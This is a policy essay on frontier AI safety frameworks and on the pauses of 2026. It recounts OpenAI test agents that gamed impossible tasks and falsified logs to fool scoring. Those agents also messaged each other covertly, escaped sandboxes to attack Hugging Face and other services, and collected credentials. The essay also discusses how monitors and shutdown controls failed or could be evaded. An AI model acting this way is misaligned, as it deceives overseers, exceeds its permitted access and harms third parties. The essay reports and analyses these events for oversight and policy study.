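Such a policy, called a safety framework, sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what the company will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves, which, taken literally, was a promise to pause.

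Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They thought a company should commit to stopping development or deployment of a model if it lacked the necessary controls, and to resuming only once it had them. Most companies instead wrote that they "may consider" steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Several measured their models' risk against that of competitors' models, which could let them all lower their standards together.

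Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%, and a company that copied the best practice on every point would have scored 54%. The scores cover written commitments, so a company with a low score might still behave well in an emergency, but outsiders could not predict what it would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Plans for dealing with loss of control of a model, the danger OpenAI faced seven months later, were among the weakest areas, and mostly described research the companies hoped to carry out.

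Some of these promises now have legal force. SB 53, California's transparency law, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines may discourage firm commitments, because a company that promises only to "consider" a pause can hardly break its promise.

Under its 2023 policy, which was firmer than most, Anthropic said it would pause training whenever it could build more capable models faster than it could meet the safety standards it had set for them. In February 2026 it replaced this clause with one under which it would delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while others continued.

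Kaplan has a point, but the new clause is easy to avoid. When several companies are closely matched, each can believe that another is ahead, and then none of them has to stop. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the risk is significant, and it would lose money by saying yes.

Even so, Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two incidents with its own agents, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The clause's wording was therefore a poor predictor of what the company would do.

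### The export order of June

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter about its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

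The government did not publish the order, so its reasons are known mainly from Anthropic. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the company announced that officials were worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards against misuse. Thomas and colleagues also mention a broader fear that military intelligence services in China or Russia could use such models.

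A restriction on foreigners is an odd response to faulty safeguards, because Americans can use the same tricks to defeat them. Officials probably relied on export law because it lets the Commerce Department control what foreigners receive, while no American law provides for recalling a dangerous AI model. Even this use of export law was unprecedented and open to legal challenge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

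Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

In late June the department let Anthropic give some trusted partners access to the models. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again the next day, less than three weeks after its withdrawal. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributed the decision to safeguards that Anthropic had added. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was not clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

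Nobody outside the government and Anthropic can tell whether the warning behind the order was sound. Officials published the scope of the 2014 pause on virus research, so scientists could object that it should not cover the MERS mouse studies. In June 2026 critics had nothing comparable to assess. Keeping the exact method of defeating the safeguards secret was sensible, because publishing it would have helped people use it. But the government could have described the type of misuse it feared and the test that the models had to pass, so that other developers would have known what to fix in their own models.

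The order may have mattered more as an example than as a restriction. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW, and OpenAI did so at first. That month Donald Trump had signed an executive order that asked for voluntary early access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis in Lawfare, nevertheless called the result a licensing system in practice.

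### The attack on Hugging Face

The June order concerned what people might do with a finished model, whereas the trouble in July came from models that OpenAI was still testing.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It ran the test in sealed-off sandboxes and left out many of the safeguards it puts on public products, to see what the models were capable of. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

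Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with each other were among those 198.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work alone and be unable to communicate, found a way to leave messages for one another. In five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

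METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They had already worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for, but they believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Many agents recognised that breaking into another company's systems was outside their task but joined in anyway. One hesitated because the action was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

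For people who warn about losing control of AI, the attack was partial confirmation. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access for the group, in line with instrumental convergence. The attack did not bear out the more extreme fears, since the agents were after a test score, often got in each other's way, and did not prevent OpenAI from shutting the test down.

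Some evidence also supports Yann LeCun's view that bad engineering was to blame. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. But developers have to test new models before all the safeguards are ready, so it is hardly comforting if a model's good behaviour depends on them.

The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face. They also broke into four other services, according to Fortune (2026). Kahn wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged dozens more incidents in the following weeks. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In others, agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users.

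### Eight weeks of missed signs

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Its own chronology includes these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | After the agents' activity causes an outage, security staff begin an investigation and close one route the agents had used |
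| 8 July | Staff finish rebuilding the affected system, and agents regain internet access the same day |
| 11 July | The main attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has broken into its systems |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

The team that noticed the agents in late May saw that they were communicating and getting out, which was the most important fact about them. But the managers who handled the outage in July did not know how significant this was. They treated it as an ordinary security problem, repaired the system and restarted the test. Similarly, the officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not know that engineers still opposed it.

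OpenAI had software that reads its models' reasoning and flags suspicious plans, but had not turned it on for this test. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI had improved the software by studying this incident. METR also found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of what they were doing. They did it to fool the scoring system, but the same trick could fool a monitor that relies on those records.

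METR's investigation is the best independent check on OpenAI's account, though a limited one. Two METR employees and a researcher from another safety organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of it to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove unpublished information from their report. Their remit excluded the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. Outsiders therefore had to rely on OpenAI's account of the signs missed in May and of whether the repairs were any good.

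### The first halt at OpenAI

OpenAI decided on its own to pause several kinds of work, for different lengths of time. Right after the attack, it stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the suspended work case by case and let some of it resume.

The two-week pause, which began in late July, covered reinforcement learning on the newest models OpenAI meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. OpenAI had particular reason to look at this stage. When it searched the records of a training run behind the research model, it found that agents had increasingly probed for hidden files and for the limits of their environment, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold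 after the two weeks.

On 7 August, while the pause was under way, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. This gave OpenAI a second reason for caution, as it had promised to pause after this kind of finding. Some training and tests of Astra went ahead under OpenAI's strictest security rules, while a large share of the work remained suspended until it met those rules.

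The company was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The timing deserves some suspicion because the framework was just starting to constrain it, but OpenAI's stated reason was reasonable. It wanted the framework to cover training as well as release, and the July attack had happened before the model's release.

The main lasting burden is monitoring. OpenAI now requires it whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests, and for all tool use by Astra. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It also moved staff from other work to security and alignment.

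Perhaps the most interesting change is OpenAI's rule for the most serious alerts. The staff on call have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The person who wants to continue has to show that it is safe, as under the strong versions of the precautionary principle. A rule this strict is practical because stopping one training run for an hour or two causes little disruption, so the company can tolerate many false alarms. The same rule would be far more disruptive if each alarm stopped a whole company for a month.

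OpenAI had learned from another pause that working on observed failures can help. After several incidents, it suspended internal use of a model designed to work for long periods and turned the incidents into tests. OpenAI reported that better results on the tests were associated with safer behaviour once the model was back in use.

### The second halt

On 20 September another OpenAI agent reached the internet during an information-search test in which it was supposed to have no internet access. It found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

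OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and announced that it had again paused training of its most advanced models. This halt was broader than the first. Micah Carroll, who works on OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that "all inference" for the most capable models had stopped. Inference means running a model, so staff could not use these models internally either.

The immediate harm was small, but the timing was bad because OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) that these incidents did not appear to involve private information. In one, agents had copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without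 being told to.

The chatbot queries may also not have been the only incident. The evaluation group Transluce had found signs that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI did not reply when Kahn asked about it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported that the model's shutdown switch had failed. If so, that failure is more worrying than the escape, because the 30-minute rule is useful only if staff can stop a model.

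This time OpenAI stated a clearer condition for resuming. It would have to confirm that it had closed the gap and then do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. That week Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

On 23 October, four weeks after announcing the halt, OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its best models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline and plans to continue doing so until it thinks its safeguards are good enough.

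### Whether the first fixes should have been enough

In August, OpenAI wrote that it had designed its new controls so that a single compromised program or service would not by itself let an agent reach the internet. A month later, an agent got out through one gap. However, OpenAI had also written that it was only beginning to put the new requirements into effect. It reserved the strictest ones for Astra and for work involving hacking, so an information search may have had weaker protection.

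But OpenAI should have expected the agents to find another way out in September, even with the routes used in July closed, because they had already done so once. On 8 July staff closed the known routes, rebuilt the system and restarted the test, and the agents were back on the internet that day. That mistake led to the attack on Hugging Face.

After July, OpenAI reduced the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for measuring performance, keeping logs and checking identities. During the second halt, it used AI agents to look for weaknesses in these remaining services. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, quotes OpenAI's October finding that nearly all of the services had flaws that gave agents limited access to the internet. One flaw was in widely used software, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier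 AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the search also helped other companies. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also lists escapes from reinforced virtual machines and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

A search on this scale before training resumed in August would probably have found many of the same flaws. OpenAI said at the time that it was investing in automated attacks on its own systems. That was the right approach, but it resumed training before it had learned enough from the attacks.

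Keeping even a few connections was risky. If ten services stay connected and each has an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw that an agent could use, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is about 65%. To bring that below 5%, OpenAI would have to reduce each service's chance to about 0.5%. Disconnecting them all is much easier than making ten complicated programs nearly perfect, particularly when thousands of agents are constantly looking for mistakes.

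The first halt still did some good. In July, hundreds of agents spent days attacking other companies, and nearly eight weeks passed between the first sign that OpenAI's staff noticed and the end of the test. In September, a single agent questioned a chatbot, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, and OpenAI announced a halt within five days. Better monitoring and luck may each explain part of the difference.

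OpenAI could have resumed work that needed no outside connection and kept the rest suspended until its own agents had tried and failed to break out, rather than choosing between a two-week pause and an indefinite one. It did roughly this in October, after a second escape had forced it to stop everything. If a pause is meant to help people learn something, it is better to end it when they have learned it than after a set number of days.

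Training offline may prepare agents poorly for work on the internet, because they have to practise on imitations of it. A better barrier also doesn't make an agent less inclined to look for a way through. OpenAI is also trying to reduce that inclination, by rewarding models that report an impossible task instead of cheating and by training them to distrust instructions from unknown agents. It expects to pause again as other problems emerge.

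### Insiders who warned

Outsiders learned about most of these events only when the companies chose to disclose them. Employees learn more, and sooner, as the OpenAI team did in late May, so it matters a great deal whether they can raise a concern without losing their jobs.

An Anthropic employee who had warned about the dangers of AI resigned in September. People who leave a company over a danger can usually speak more freely, but they stop receiving new internal information, and the field changes so fast that what they know soon goes out of date.

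The dispute at OpenAI was more bitter. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees denying that they had mishandled anything.

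Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that its work required a high degree of trust. It insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what the researchers had done.

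Korbak wrote that he was told he was being fired because of how he communicated with METR, the organisation OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

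Either side could be right on the evidence so far. An AI company has good reasons to protect some information, including security flaws it has not yet fixed, and a researcher who cares about safety can still break a sensible rule. But OpenAI made a serious accusation in public without saying what the researchers had shared or whether it did any harm. Until OpenAI explains this, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers broke confidence or were punished for speaking openly. An independent person with access to the records could settle this without publishing them.

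The effect on other employees may matter more than who was right. The three researchers wrote that the company's messages about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors work inside the company. Those monitors need employees who will talk to them. METR thanked OpenAI's staff for answering questions and collecting data during its investigation, and after October an employee might reasonably hesitate to do the same.

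METR itself had a reason to be gentle with companies, because it needed their permission to come back. Its investigators admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their decisions about editing and redactions. They stood by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing this.

Fear of dismissal also makes experts' silence less reassuring. In the first section's example, silence lowered the chance that a project was dangerous from 1% to about 0.2%, low enough to go ahead. Suppose that fear halves both true and false warnings, so that experts warn about only 40% of the dangerous projects and 5% of the safe ones. A warning would be as reliable as before, since both kinds have fallen in the same proportion. But out of 10,000 projects, 60 of the 100 dangerous ones would now pass without a warning, along with 9,405 safe ones. The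 chance that a project nobody warned about is dangerous would be about 0.6%, which is above the 0.4% at which a pause was worthwhile. A company that frightens its own experts would therefore have to pause more often, because it could no longer treat their silence as sufficient evidence of safety.

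## Proposals of 2026 for a slower pace

When OpenAI and Anthropic halted their own work in 2026, their rivals could carry on. People at both companies therefore began asking for ways to slow the whole industry, and by December they had proposed outside evaluators, compulsory waits and limits on the models. Some critics instead wanted to ration the computing power that companies use for research. None of these proposals was federal law, and one group of forecasters estimated that the companies' proposals would delay development by between a few days and five months.

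### From the June paper to the November essays

On 4 June Anthropic published a paper on recursive self-improvement. According to Fudan University's summary, by May Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80% of the new code in the company's own software, up from less than 10% before early 2025. Engineers were adding about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, though this does not mean they made eight times as much progress. Anthropic thought AI might be approaching the point of building its successors without much human oversight. It became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

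A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signers, among them Amodei and Pachocki. By an early estimate, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

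The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had talked to many of them and found that they wanted the option of a pause, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. This made the statement much easier to sign than the 2023 letter, since people can agree to prepare for an emergency without agreeing on how near it is. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the wording was far too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed that way about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately.

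On 12 September, Amodei went further and called for slower progress now. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and a sharp acceleration since the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing role in building AI. He proposed embedded evaluators (outsiders with almost as much access as employees), then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had already raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with his staff. On 14 September, Altman announced that OpenAI now wrote a *safety case*, a documented argument that an activity is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning run that it expected to improve its models greatly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were also discussing a shared standards body,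 according to 李's *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*.

The White House issued its Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) credits the Accord with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. He also outlines a possible federal law. Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people.

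### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He has committed Anthropic to this and wants the law to require it of every frontier company.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three things to track: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has published its own figures, and it plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor such measures.

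Every other proposal depends on evaluators who can check it, though evaluators do not slow anything down themselves. They might also have helped at OpenAI, where managers missed the significance of what one team noticed in May. An outsider who heard about it could have raised it with someone outside the team's chain of command.

A company that wanted to hide something could keep it out of written records or move the work to systems the evaluators never see. Even if nothing is hidden, a few people cannot read everything, as METR found at OpenAI. Dependence is a subtler problem, because an evaluator whom the company pays or can dismiss has a reason to be lenient. METR had such a reason at OpenAI. Anthropic's June policy proposals included a partial remedy. The Decoder reports that evaluators would have no financial ties to the companies, and that a rating and assignment system would stop companies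 from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

### A wait before AI helps to build AI

Amodei's most original proposal would require a company that has trained a model with significantly greater abilities to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the abilities of later models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. During the wait, the company could still study the model, and Amodei's wording does not forbid selling it.

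The wait gives people time to find faults in a new model before it helps to build its successor. A model that starts this work immediately could pass on a fault that nobody has noticed. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. He doesn't want to ban all use of AI in AI research, because companies have used models for years for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data.

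A wait delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the older model. Suppose that a new model doubles the speed of research, and that the next model would take six months to build without its help. Researchers who can use the new model at once finish in three months. With a two-month wait, they do two months' work at the old speed and the remaining four months' work at double speed, so they finish in four. The wait has cost them one month. In general, if a new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of length *w* costs

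*w* × (1 − 1/*s*),

as long as the next model would take longer than the wait to build. When a new model adds only a quarter to the speed of research, a 60-day wait costs 12 days. When it makes research ten times as fast, the same wait costs 54. The rule therefore has little effect while AI adds little, and the most effect when progress is most likely to get out of hand, which is a good feature in a safety rule.

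The obvious way to avoid the wait is to improve models in small steps. Ten updates that each make a model 5% better by some measure add up to a 63% improvement, and the company could argue that none of them was significant. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every model with the last one that had completed its wait. Policing what staff do with the new model during the wait would be harder. They might use it for safety research and learn something that also makes the next model more capable, or quietly ask it for advice. Evaluators could look for this in the company's records of who used which model for what.

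### How much time the proposals would buy

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, put these ideas into its forecasting model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the delay to two milestones: AI that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

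| Wait after each new model | Assumption | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | Starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | Continues throughout the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

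The top row describes Amodei's proposed law. Anthropic is adopting the 14-day wait on its own, as an experiment, for models that advance the frontier. In both rows, the later milestone is delayed more than the earlier one, as expected if each new generation of models adds another delay.

Lifland calls the assumptions for the 60-to-90-day wait generous. Congress is very unlikely to pass such a law by January 2027, and Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models. The figures are medians of wide distributions and come from people who expect AI to speed up research enormously. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues think the evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but are less sure of its consequences. By the formula above, anyone who expects a smaller speed-up should also expect the wait to gain less time, though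 they have less reason to want it.

In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Even if the estimates are right, a wait of 60 to 90 days would fall short of that goal, providing less than half a year. The agency could extend the wait, but Amodei gave no rule for when it should.

Anthropic's six-week training delay would have an even smaller effect. It applies to *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Lifland's model estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei nevertheless called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals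 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

They can both be right. Anthropic will have a better model to sell six weeks later than it otherwise would, which could lose it customers. But its researchers will keep working in the meantime, and the run will benefit from what they learn. Amodei also wanted time to protect the finished model from theft and improve its alignment, so the delay is more for fixing problems than for slowing AI down. Six weeks may well be enough to fix some known security problems.

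### Rationing computing power for research

Lifland likes the waiting period but would prefer a compute cap, a limit on the computing power a company may use for AI research. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, ranks the options in the same order. A cap would cover experiments and the AI agents that help run them, and companies could still use the rest of their chips to serve customers.

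The argument for a cap is that it restrains the research itself, while a limit on training alone would let companies build up an overhang of better methods. That objection to the 2023 letter is stronger now that AI can do much of the inventing. Stein-Perlman also worries that Chinese spies would steal the accumulated methods and that the United States would then abandon the slowdown.

A cap also relies on something inspectors can count. They can find out how many chips a company has and roughly what it uses them for, but nobody can measure how safe a model is. Anthropic's published breakdown of its computing power is a first version of the accounts a cap would require.

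A company could cheat by recording research as customer service, or by renting computers through another firm. Some work is both research and customer service, because a company learns from what its customers' agents do. Efficiency gains would also weaken the cap. If better methods tripled what researchers get from each chip every year, a fixed cap would allow nine times as much effective research after two years. The regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to hold research steady, and companies would know far more about their own efficiency than the regulator does.

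### Power to block a model

Under Amodei's plan, the government could also stop a company from training, using or selling a model whose abilities pass a set threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Companies would assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would also examine the models. Anthropic's June proposals added a risk report at least every six months, notice of serious security incidents within 15 days, and penalties for false statements.

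This proposal is the most direct and the hardest to apply fairly, because a regulator has to decide which abilities are dangerous and then whether the safeguards are good enough. Amodei wants a defined procedure that rules out "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and he has reason to, since officials made Anthropic withdraw two models in June without publishing the order. Lifland supports the power to block but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of assessing these risks is so immature. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone could gather strong evidence that resuming was safe, even if it was.

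The companies also produce most of the evidence. They can choose favourable tests or stop training just below a threshold, and a well-written safety case may persuade a regulator without being right. Pachocki expects more capable models to get better at recognising when people are testing them, so a model could behave well in the tests and differently afterwards, even if the company did not intend to mislead the regulator.

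The blocking rule still has an advantage over a waiting period or a cap, which slow careful and careless companies equally. A company can avoid a block by making its models safer. This works only if the tests are hard to fool, so the case for blocking will get stronger as the tests improve.

### OpenAI's limits on perplexity

OpenAI's proposal uses a more technical measure, log-perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. If it gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Log-perplexity is the average loss over a long text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 would score about 0.69.

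Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this kind of prediction, and that later training mainly harnesses it. Based on recent progress, he expects models to gain further transformative abilities when they score between roughly 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know which ones. He proposes that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until people reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the software that reads a model's written reasoning.

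A week later, Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people should keep control by limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them, with limits that could loosen as safety methods improve. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not propose a first limit, anyone to check compliance or any penalty for breaking the rules. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) thought the plan was a fancy way of proposing no limits at all. That seems a bit harsh, since the plan at least names a quantity that people could debate, but it doesn't require anyone to stop until OpenAI chooses a limit.

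Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because their models divide text differently. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their average losses per token are 0.7 and 0.5, so the second looks far more advanced. A limit on loss per token would therefore have stopped Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was easy and that they had not made a specific proposal. Measuring loss per character of the same text would solve most of the problem.

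On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's loss figures and set out three objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but thinks it is a poor limit by itself.

Loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan compared several of OpenAI's older models on a combined test of ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

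A company could also make its model's loss look worse while leaving the model almost as useful. Suppose that one token in 1,000 contains some rare symbol, and the company trains its model to give those tokens a probability of about two in a billion. The loss on each is 20, which adds 0.02 to the average. That increase equals the full width of Pachocki's range, yet the model is as useful as before for nearly everything. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) makes the same point with a model that never uses the letter Z.

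Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies barred from further pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models learn to do things nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that companies could also spend the time looking for better training methods.

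Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements" and had himself listed the problems of comparing companies and of advances made after pretraining. Kaplan wants to add three measurements: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He thinks they could be combined with Amodei's waiting period. The two companies' positions are closer than they appear in the exchange, and Larsen and colleagues would also accept a perplexity limit as one part of a larger system. Companies have much less reason to disguise their loss if doing so gains them nothing on the other measures.

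### Do the companies mean it?

Anthropic had a lot to gain from a reputation for building powerful AI carefully. Amodei's September essay appeared about six weeks before the company publicly filed to sell shares, and his November essay less than two weeks after the shares began trading. The shares rose about 8% on the morning of the November essay, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), which cites Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the plan to hurt profits.

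The timing looks less suspicious over a longer period. Anthropic has published safety policies since 2023, and months before the offering it asked for a way to pause. Someone planning to sell shares or someone truly worried could have written these essays, so the essays alone should not do much to persuade a sceptic.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic since 2025 of spreading fear to obtain rules that hurt start-ups. He argues that the fixed costs of regulation favour large firms. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.04% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20%.

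Sacks's argument fits some of these proposals much better than others. Audits, risk reports and resident evaluators have largely fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies, though a law could reduce that burden by applying only to companies that train frontier models, which are few and rich. A waiting period or a compute cap would most restrict the company with the best model or the most chips, and would give its competitors time to catch up. It would be strange for Amodei to ask for these if he wanted only to protect Anthropic's position. He also opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with the new rules, although that would be worth a lot to Anthropic.

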